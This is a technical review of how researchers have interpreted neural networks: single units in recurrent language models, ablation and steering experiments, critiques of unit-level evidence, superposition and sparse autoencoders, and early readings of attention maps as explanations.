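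Elman (1990) studied whole hidden states instead of single units. A recurrent network with 150 hidden units learned to predict the next word in 10,000 short sentences, such as "woman smash plate", built from 29 words. The input codes contained no information about grammar or meaning. Elman averaged each word's hidden states over all its contexts, then grouped the 29 averages by similarity. The groups separated nouns from verbs, living things from objects, and humans from other animals.

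A footnote in the same paper credits Tony Plate with a serious objection. A hidden state depends heavily on the words that came before, and words of the same category tend to follow the same words. Averaging hidden states over contexts could therefore put "cat" near "mouse" even if the network had learned nothing. An untrained network would have been a good baseline.

McClelland and co-authors trained an Elman network on strings from a small artificial grammar. When the network had as few hidden units as possible, its hidden states came to match the states of the grammar. But a network could recognise the strings perfectly without this match, so a network that does a task well may contain nothing that a person would recognise.

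### Units picked out by eye

The studies of the 2010s differ mainly in how strongly their evidence links a unit to its supposed role. The weakest evidence consists of examples the researcher chose. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to read *War and Peace* and the Linux source code one character at a time and predict the next character. This task is useful for studying memory because some characters depend on much earlier text. For example, a closing quotation mark depends on an opening one, and a line break depends on the length of the line so far, since lines in this copy of *War and Peace* broke about every 70 characters.

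To find interpretable units, the researchers ran text through a trained network, coloured each character by the value of one unit (from red for −1 to blue for +1), and looked for patterns. One unit's value started high on each line and fell steadily until the line break. Others were active inside quotation marks, code comments, or the brackets after "if". Another became more active as the code was more deeply indented.

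The quotation unit stayed active through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though the training signal could pass back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such units first develop on shorter passages and then also work on longer ones.

Most units had no such pattern. In a blog post from the same year, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) estimated that about 5% behaved in interesting and interpretable ways. The post gives no criterion for counting a unit as interpretable, so the figure is best read as an impression. Karpathy also called many of the conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is large and spreads most of its information over many units.

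The paper has better evidence that the networks as a whole use distant text. Karpathy and colleagues compared an LSTM with a model that predicts each character from only the previous 20. When a curly bracket in the Linux code had been opened within the last 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better at predicting the closing one. At greater distances it was clearly better, with the largest gains at distances up to about 60 characters. Some part of the LSTM must therefore keep track of the open bracket. The coloured text makes particular units good candidates for this role, but the researchers did not ablate them or report how often the quotation unit was active outside quotations.

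### Units that predict a label

A unit's role is more convincing if its activation predicts a label on texts that nobody hand-picked. The best-known example comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever's 2017 OpenAI paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained one layer of 4,096 units for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character also changes how the previous hidden state feeds into the next one. It was trained only to predict the next character, without star ratings or any other labels.

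Radford and colleagues then used the network's final state after each review as input to a simple classifier, which they trained on labelled reviews. When they had few labelled examples, the classifier worked best with an L1 penalty, which means that training minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on unit j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A unit keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by more than the weight adds to the penalty, so most weights become zero. The benefit of this penalty suggested that most units were irrelevant to sentiment. The researchers then compared how much each unit contributed to the classifier and found one that stood out.

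They tested this unit on IMDB film reviews, which the network had not seen in training. Its final activations formed two separate humps, one for favourable reviews and one for hostile ones. A single cut-off between them gave the following result:

| method | accuracy on IMDB |
|---|---|
| classifier based on counts of words and short phrases | 91.87% |
| the sentiment unit alone | 92.30% |
| all 4,096 units | 92.88% |
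| best published system at the time | 94.09% |

The other 4,095 units added only 0.58 percentage points. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the one unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model had retained. The result shows that the unit contains nearly everything the classifier needs, but the other units might contain much of the same information. A later re-analysis tested this by removing the unit.

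It is also unclear why sentiment should end up in a single unit. Radford and colleagues called this an open question and offered two partial answers. The first is that a review's tone helps predict what comes next. The second is that an LSTM's gates multiply its state one coordinate at a time, which may favour storing a quantity in one coordinate rather than many.

The features the network learned were also fairly specific to reviews. The full set of units beat earlier methods on sentences from film and product reviews, but was not noticeably better at distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones. On a large set of Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold, reaching 95.22%. A classifier based on phrase counts scored slightly higher, at 95.64%.

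Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, turned this kind of search into a general procedure. They recorded the activations of translation networks and language models for each word, then trained a classifier on those activations to predict the word's part of speech, grammatical form or semantic category. The classifier combined an L1 penalty with a penalty on squared weights, which makes it less likely to pick one unit from a group of similar units and ignore the rest. They then ranked the units by the size of their weights in the classifier.

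To check the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom 10% of units and set the others to zero. They also retrained the classifier from scratch on each group. For English parts of speech in a translation network, the accuracies were:

| units available | others set to zero | classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|
| all | 93.5% | – |
| top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Information about parts of speech exists throughout the network, since even the lowest-ranked tenth of units reached 80.6% after retraining. All but a few units seem nearly useless in the middle column, but a low weight may only mean that the classifier got the same information from another unit.

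A baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag scored 91.6%, only 1.9 points below the classifier with all units and above both retrained versions. The classifier scored below this baseline in two of the twelve comparisons. Much of what the classifier extracts could therefore simply be the identity of the word.

The number of units needed for a category varied widely. Dalvi and colleagues counted the units that together made up a quarter of the classifier's weight for each category. Names of months needed only a couple, question adverbs such as "where" fewer than ten, and nouns and verbs several dozen. Small closed sets of words are evidently easier to assign to a few units, but even for these sets the match can be imperfect. The ten words that most strongly activated the month unit included "presidential", and the list for a negation unit included "appeal". Researchers later paid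 much more attention to polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things.

### Removing units

Ablation gives stronger evidence than prediction. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, largely the same team as Dalvi's, looked for important units without using labels. They reasoned that units are probably important if separately trained networks develop similar ones. They trained 18 networks on United Nations documents, three for each of five target languages and three that only copied English.

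One of their rankings gives unit i the score

$$\text{score}(i) = \max_j |\rho(x_i, x_j)|$$

where $x_i$ lists the unit's activations on a set of words, j runs over all units in the other networks, and ρ is the correlation. For example, if a unit in the Spanish network rises and falls with some unit in the Arabic network at a correlation of −0.9, and nothing else matches it better, it scores 0.9.

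They then set units to zero in an English–Spanish network with 500 units in the layer under study. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human version, from 0 to 100. Zeroing the 50 top-ranked units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. So the ranking identifies units that the network depends on. Many of the top units had simple roles. Position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variation in one unit's activation, and the current word for 94% of another's.

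This makes it less likely that the roles are accidents of one training run. Most of the translation networks also had a single unit that stood out as the best detector of words inside brackets or quotation marks, much like the units Karpathy and colleagues had found by eye. A unit for verb tense in an English–Arabic network had counterparts in the other translation networks, but only weak ones in the networks that copied English, perhaps because a network has to track tense to translate but not to copy.

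Dalvi and colleagues compared the two rankings on translation. Removing the units with the largest classifier weights for parts of speech harmed translation less than removing the top units in the correlation ranking, but more than removing the bottom ones. The units that best predict a linguist's labels are therefore not necessarily the ones the network most depends on. The experiment removed 50 units at once, so it doesn't show what any single unit does.

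Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, designed a much more specific test, based on subject-verb agreement. They used a language model that other researchers had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units. In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", not with the closer noun "cars". The model is correct if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet". The researchers generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence pattern and singular or plural nouns, then repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units ablated (set to zero) in turn.

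Two units stood out. These are some of the accuracies, with a dash where ablation reduced accuracy by less than ten points:

| beginning of the sentence | intact | unit 776 ablated | unit 988 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
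| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Ablating unit 988 seriously reduced accuracy only when the subject was singular, and ablating unit 776 only when it was plural. This selectivity is much better evidence of a specific role than a general loss of accuracy, which could come from any damage to the network. No other single ablation consistently reduced accuracy to around chance (50%) on the hard sentences. On a set of natural sentences, ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but ablating unit 988 had little effect, so the singular unit would have been easy to miss without the artificial sentences.

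Lakretz and colleagues also examined how the two units use their gates. To remember a singular subject, unit 988 should ideally behave like this:

| word | forget gate | add gate | new content | stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| near | 1 | 0 | ignored | −1 |
| the | 1 | 0 | ignored | −1 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | ignored | −1 |

The gates clear the old value at "boy", store a new one, and protect it from "cars". The measured values followed this pattern closely, except that the add gate stayed partly open just after the subject. The researchers speculated that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number. The units' connections to the output also fit, with opposite signs for singular and plural verbs.

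The gates still need a signal that the verb has not yet appeared. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence's grammatical structure, and examined the units with the largest weights. Unit 1150 became more active between the subject and its verb, even when another verb came in between, and its activity dropped abruptly after the subject's own verb. It also had unusually strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their add gates. When active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their values and block new ones.

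The evidence for unit 1150 is less direct. The researchers ablated the syntax units as a group and compared the result with ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size. Ablating the syntax units reduced accuracy significantly more than ablating the random groups did on most of the tests with an intervening noun. The evidence for the role of unit 1150 itself comes from its activity and its connections.

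Even in this network, ten other units also carry number, though these short-range units switch to the number of the most recent noun. Because of them, ablating either of the two long-range units did not reduce accuracy on the easiest sentences. Ablating the ten short-range units did reduce accuracy on easy sentences. When the full network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units usually still held the right number, so the short-range units may have outweighed them. The main findings also held in networks trained from different random starting points.

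This account is detailed enough to predict that a network with one such mechanism will have trouble keeping two subjects in memory at once. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that the LSTM fell below chance on some sentences with one long dependency inside another. People also made many errors on these sentences but stayed above chance.

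### Setting units to control the output

If a unit represents sentiment or tense, setting it to a chosen value should change the output in a predictable direction. Such a result supports the label researchers have given the unit, whereas ablation can show only that the network depends on it.

Radford and colleagues tried this with the sentiment unit by holding it at +1 or −1 for every character as the network generated reviews. With the unit at +1, the network produced text such as "Best hammock ever! Stays in place and holds it's shape." With the unit at −1, one review included a complaint about a blank package and the phrase "A waste of time and money."

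The negative setting worked less cleanly. All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained praise. One began "Great little item" before complaining that it was hard to attach to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggested that this might be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They printed a handful of random samples and did not measure how often the setting worked. The samples do show that the unit can influence what the network writes, which the IMDB score could not show.

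Bau and colleagues measured success rates. For this experiment they didn't use the correlation ranking. They chose units by how well each one predicted the tense, number or gender of the corresponding word in the translation. They then replaced a unit's activation with a value based on its averages for the two options, such as past and present, and checked whether the translated word changed as intended. The best results for English–Spanish were:

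| intended change | units changed | success rate |
|---|---|---|
| past to present | 1 | 67% |
| present to past | 1 | 49% |
| number | 5 | 37% |
| gender | 5 | 21% |

The unit clearly affects tense, but changing it often removes the original tense without supplying the new one. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, only 85 stayed in the past, but 311 lost their tense altogether. In the opposite direction, 1,363 of 3,235 verbs lost their tense, nearly as many as became past. Overall translation quality fell modestly, by about 2 BLEU points for the best tense setting.

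Changing more than five units did not improve the results for gender. Bau and colleagues suspected that number and gender are spread over more units than tense. The gender result was disappointing because one practical aim of the work was to correct translations that assume a doctor is a man and a nurse is a woman.

The size of the change also matters. When Bau and colleagues translated "The interested parties" into Spanish, a small change to a number unit turned the plural "Las partes interesadas" into the correct singular "La parte interesada". A larger change produced "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular but meaningless. Some of their tense examples needed much more extreme values, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, which doesn't usually mark tense. An LSTM's hidden state can only lie between −1 and 1, so the rest of the network never receives such values in normal use.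 These examples show that forcing a unit can change the tense of a translation, but they are weaker evidence about how the network normally determines tense.

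## Objections to evidence from single units

Radford and colleagues inferred from the sentiment unit's accuracy that it held almost everything their network had retained about sentiment. In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested that inference by deleting the unit from the inputs of the sentiment classifier and training the classifier again. They used the network that Radford and colleagues had released and four collections of labelled reviews. The accuracies were:

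| units given to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| all except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| the sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment unit, accuracy fell by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the Stanford sentences it rose slightly. They then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each with 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit. A random set of 100 units includes the sentiment unit only about 2.4% of the time, so the rest of the network must hold plenty of information about sentiment.

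A unit can predict well without being needed because other units may carry the same information less clearly. Suppose the tone of a review is either +1 or −1, and the activation of one strong unit equals the tone plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The sign of the activation matches the tone 89% of the time. Another 100 weak units have noise with a standard deviation of 5, so each is right only 58% of the time. If their noise is independent, averaging their activations reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign of the average is right 98% of the time. A classifier that uses all 101 units is right 99% of the time, so deleting the strong unit lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, even though it is by far the best single predictor. In a real network the units share some of their noise, so averaging helps less.

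Comparing 100 units with one somewhat understates the value of the sentiment unit, which alone comes within about three points of the whole network. More importantly, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, not from the language model, so their result shows that the classifier can do without it but not whether the language model can. Radford and colleagues did intervene in the language model in their generation test, and holding the unit at a fixed value changed the tone of the text. That remains good evidence that the network uses the unit, but not that sentiment affects the output only through it.

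Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the network's final state depends heavily on how a text ends. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used the average state over the whole text still scored 89.13%. The high scores on ordinary reviews may therefore be partly due to reviewers' habit of ending with a verdict.

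### Selective units and ablation

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked more generally whether units with an obvious role matter more than others. They worked with image classifiers and measured each unit's class selectivity,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then ablated the units one at a time and recorded how much the network's errors grew.

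Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much ablating it harmed the network. The correlation was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a larger network for photographs. In the larger network, ablating more selective units therefore tended to do less harm, though nearly all of that relationship came from the early layers. They concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading. However, they measured selectivity only for whole classes, and said the result might not apply to units that detect features such as fur or wheels.

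Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and got the same result for overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each class. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. With 365 classes, a large drop in one class barely changes the average. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10% in some class when ablated.

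Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some classes will do badly by chance. But the damaged classes usually matched what the unit responded to. For example, ablating a waterfall detector hurt the classification of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. The grammatical number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in a language model behave similarly. Ablating the plural unit does serious harm only when the subject is plural, and an average over all sentences would have hidden much of that harm.

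*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can show whether a trained network depends on its selective units, but not whether the network needed to develop them. Answering that second question requires training networks with a penalty on selectivity and measuring how well they perform.

### Units and random directions

All of this assumes that single units are the right thing to examine. A network with two units could store two features, a favourable tone and a mention of food, with one unit for each. It could also store them after a rotation of 45 degrees:

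| text | unit 1 | unit 2 | rotated unit 1 | rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favourable | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| about food | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the rotation, both units respond to both tone and food, but no information is lost. If the next layer used unit 1 to measure tone, it can now add the two rotated units and multiply by 0.71, which gives 1, 0, 1 and 0 as before. The output is identical, but a researcher who looked at one unit at a time would find that each mixes tone and food.

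Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that there is no reason to prefer units to other directions in real networks. Researchers usually interpreted a unit by finding the images that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues did this for units and then for random directions, each of which is a random weighted mixture of all the units in a layer. In both cases, the images in each set looked alike, such as handwritten digits with the same curved stroke. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. They added that rotating a set of word vectors makes no difference, so the individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything.

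Some earlier work on single units offered only rows of example images as evidence, with no score. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) introduced a score in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They assembled images labeled for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the image regions with the top 0.5% of activations and measured their overlap with each concept. A unit counted as a detector if the overlap was more than 4% of the total area covered by the regions and the concept together, which is a lenient standard.

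Applying a random rotation to a layer of 256 units reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. But after the layers above it were retrained, the network classified scenes about as well from the rotated layer (51.7%) as from the original one (51.9%). So the units in this network were much easier to interpret than random directions, even though the task did not require it. One possible reason, which Radford and colleagues suggested for the sentiment unit, is that networks apply many operations to each unit separately.

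The study also suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single units and random mixtures of units. For some mixtures, the top images looked as consistent as those for a single unit, for example in showing heads, but the mixtures matched the concept less well over the whole collection.

### The same BERT unit in four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in a language model. They took 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a general sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They ran each sentence through BERT and kept the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at a marker before the first word. Researchers often use these numbers to represent the whole sentence. They then listed the ten sentences from each source that most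 strongly activated a given unit.

Unit 221's top sentences had a different theme in each dataset. The Quora sentences were all questions about the meaning of songs, which made the unit look easy to interpret. But the sentences from the question-answering passages described events on particular dates, such as a Battle of Britain pilot ramming a bomber in September 1940. In the sentences from the novels, people were pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

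To find out how common this was, the researchers had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or a random selection. These are the shares of sets in which both annotators found a pattern:

| ten sentences chosen by | sets | pattern found by both |
|---|---|---|
| activation of a unit | 25 | 80% |
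| activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| chance | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were therefore at least partly real. But units had no advantage over random directions, and a typical unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Someone who used only one source would have reported a clear meaning for most units.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two facts. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to be neighbours and have something in common. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different cluster at that end. Annotators who were eager to find patterns strengthened the illusion. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 in 40.

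Some units did have a consistent association with particular words. The researchers divided each source's sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of unit-word pairs in one source, and almost never in the same direction in all four sources. It happened in all four for 1.9% of pairs, though the words were mostly common ones such as "can" and "was".

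*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responds to this objection by selecting units according to their effect on the output. It studies units that raise the probability of one particular next word, which should have the same effect in any context, and draws examples from a much more varied collection of text. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a unit reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

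### Encoded information and used information

Dalvi and colleagues ranked units with a probe, then checked the ranking by giving the same kind of probe only the top units. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) pointed out that a high score on this check could reflect either a good ranking or a good probe.

They compared the ranking from Dalvi's linear probe with one from a Gaussian probe, which models each unit's activations for each label as a bell curve. They tested each ranking with both probes to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the probe. They also added a third ranking that needs no probe, which compares a unit's average activation for, say, past-tense and present-tense words and puts the units with the largest differences first. For comparison, they tried random rankings and all three rankings in reverse.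 The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, mostly in multilingual BERT.

In just over half of the combinations, at least one probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other probe did with the units it ranked highest. With only a few units, the linear probe also did better using the Gaussian probe's ranking than its own. Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorising which words had which label, which is not evidence about the units. The check researchers had been using therefore often tested the probe rather than the units.

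Antverg and Belinkov then dropped the probes and changed the units inside the model. Ablation did surprisingly little. In the second layer, they could set about 400 of the 768 units to zero without affecting the predicted words, and the top-ranked units were no more important than others. So they tried pushing the units towards a different label. To turn a present-tense word into a past-tense one, they replaced the activations h of the chosen units with

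$$h + \alpha\,(q_{\text{past}} - q_{\text{present}})$$

where each q is the average activation for words in that tense, and α is larger for higher-ranked units. The change succeeded if the model predicted the same verb in another form, such as "slept" for "sleeps". A different verb or a nonsensical word counted as a failure. These are the success rates in the second layer, with the number of units changed by the point where adding more stopped helping:

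| ranking | English tense | Spanish number | Spanish gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear probe | 39% (60 units) | 28% (110) | 29% (50) |
| Gaussian probe | 26% (150) | 19% (100) | 25% (80) |
| no probe | 38% (30) | 35% (60) | 37% (50) |

The ranking without a probe usually came last at selecting units that predict labels, but it was the best or nearly the best at finding units that change the output. The Gaussian ranking, which was best at finding small sets of informative units, did worst on this second test. Units that contain information about tense are evidently not always the ones the model uses to produce a tense.

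These changes were extreme, like some of those Bau and colleagues made to tense. They moved the highest-ranked unit by eight times the average difference between the labels. But changes this large had no effect on the output when the ranking was reversed, so the choice of units clearly mattered.

### More features than units

Polysemantic units had already been found in image networks. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes one whose ideal image mixed a yellow dog and a bathtub. If rotation were the only cause of such units, rotating the layer back would give every feature its own unit. This may be impossible under the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have units.

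Two units can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart: A along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, the layer's state is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a next layer that ignores negative values recovers A exactly. When A and B are both present, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and each appears at half its true strength. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. The first unit responds to all three features and the second to B and C, and no rotation can give each feature its own unit.

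In general, the hypothesis says that a layer's state x is approximately

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where the $f_j$ are the directions of m features, m is much larger than the number of units, and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero for any given text. Researchers in this tradition therefore look for directions instead of units. Tigges and colleagues returned to sentiment in 2023, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, and found that a single direction in several transformers largely tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Removing that direction inside the model, a test that Donnelly and Roegiest had not made with the sentiment unit, eliminated 76% of its above-chance accuracy on film-review sentences.

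Finding one direction this way requires knowing what to look for. Sparse autoencoders search for thousands at once without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that turns a layer's state x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from z. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt state. The second term is the L1 penalty that Radford and colleagues had used to pick out the sentiment unit, and newer versions often limit the number of non-zero entries directly. Each entry of z has its own direction in the layer, and the hope is that these directions match the model's features. Early work in 2023, including *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), applied the method to small transformers. Researchers found entries for DNA sequences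 and legal language, and by 2024 had scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

### Controls for sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check these directions against, so researchers rely on indirect scores. For one common score, a language model describes the texts that activate a feature, and researchers then test whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to transformers with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights.

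The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the largest models. In another control, each word got a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network passes on structure already in the text. For example, each word is rare, so a feature that responds to a single word is sparse and very easy to describe.

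Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores missed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, they still responded to only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't prove that sparse autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, though they explicitly don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing more.

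Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, took a more practical approach. On 113 datasets, they compared probes that used an autoencoder's features with ordinary probes that used the model's activations directly. If the features are the concepts that a model uses, they should make good inputs for a probe, particularly when labelled examples are few or unreliable. Two members of the team, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, had helped to build the autoencoders under test, so the test was unlikely to be biased against them.

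The autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the datasets. An earlier study had found them slightly better when they could use the whole text instead of only the last position. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use the whole text too, which showed that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

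One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.64 on French translations. A researcher who had tested only English would have given it too broad a label, much as with unit 221.

The same paper also reports some evidence in favour of autoencoders. A single feature for ungrammatical sentences judged mislabelled examples clearly better than an ordinary probe did. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Gallifant and others in which autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary probes on safety-related data, although the ordinary probes used only one position. They add that even a perfect list of features might help a probe only slightly, because an ordinary probe can already find any single direction. Autoencoders may be more useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for.

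Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used stricter controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first built artificial data in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

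They then trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts fixed at random values, or allowed to move only a limited distance from them. These are the scores for the fully trained autoencoders and the restricted ones:

| measure | fully trained | restricted |
|---|---|---|
| share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| match between single features and known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
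| precise editing of the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is a serious problem for the scores, but the restricted autoencoders were not entirely random. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It could still reach a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In the version with fixed directions, training could still determine which texts activated each feature.

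Two papers from late 2026 report clearer advantages over random baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses features to match corresponding entries in different collections, and compares an autoencoder with a set of 131,072 random directions that is equally sparse on average. On biomedical tasks, the autoencoder scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on a scale where 1 means the right match always comes first. The random directions did worse on these tasks than the model's ordinary activations, so sparsity alone can't explain the result.

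*SAE-Audit* (2026) predicts properties of clinical trials. To predict a trial's size, a probe with an L1 penalty kept 107 autoencoder features, compared with 408 random directions. The autoencoder's features also scored higher than random directions and the layer's own units on most measures of feature quality. However, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues in its title for the interpretability of single units in a transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

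## How attention maps came to be read as explanations, 2014 to 2018

Attention maps began as pictures of word alignment, the matching of words in a translation to words in the original. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) explains that older, phrase-based systems generate each phrase of a translation from one particular source phrase, so the links between phrases explain the output. A network with attention has no such explicit links, but its weights look similar, and the survey calls it "tempting" to interpret them the same way.

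### Alignment in translation

Bahdanau and colleagues introduced attention to improve translation, especially of long sentences. On English–French news, it raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network without attention translated this phrase into French as "based on his state of health", while the network with attention translated it correctly.

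Their maps are grids with a row for each French word and a column for each English word, in which lighter squares mark larger weights. They printed four, one for a sentence they call arbitrary and three for sentences drawn at random from those 10 to 20 words long with no unknown words. Most of the light squares lie along the diagonal, because the two languages have similar word order, but they move off it where the order differs. For example, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the weight for "zone" falls on "Area", two words further on. The weight for the "l'" of "l'homme" falls on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

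Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that the alignments were linguistically plausible and agreed well with intuition, but they did not measure the agreement. They also wrote that the maps show which source positions were more important for each translated word, which goes slightly beyond alignment. They argued for attention on the basis of translation quality, so their argument depended little on how anyone interpreted the maps.

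### Captions, entailment and reading comprehension

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, applied the method to image captions. Their network represents a picture as a 14-by-14 grid of vectors and computes new weights over the grid for each word of the caption. To draw a map, they enlarged the grid 16 times and blurred it, which partly accounts for the smooth patches of light over a frisbee or a giraffe. They reported that the alignments corresponded "very strongly" with human intuition, again without measuring it, and did not explain how they chose the examples. One figure explicitly collects cases where the weight fell on the correct object.

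They also claimed that the maps added "an extra layer of interpretability". For wrong captions, such as "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard", they made the causal claim that the maps could give an intuition of why the mistake happened.

The attention weights alone can't fully support reading the map as an explanation. In one version of the network, the weighted sum is multiplied by a separate number, β, which is recomputed for each word. When β is close to 0, the next word depends mostly on the words before it, but the weights still sum to 1 and the map looks just as definite. Training also included a penalty that encouraged the network to spread its weight evenly over the picture during a caption, so the way the highlighted area moves is partly a design choice.

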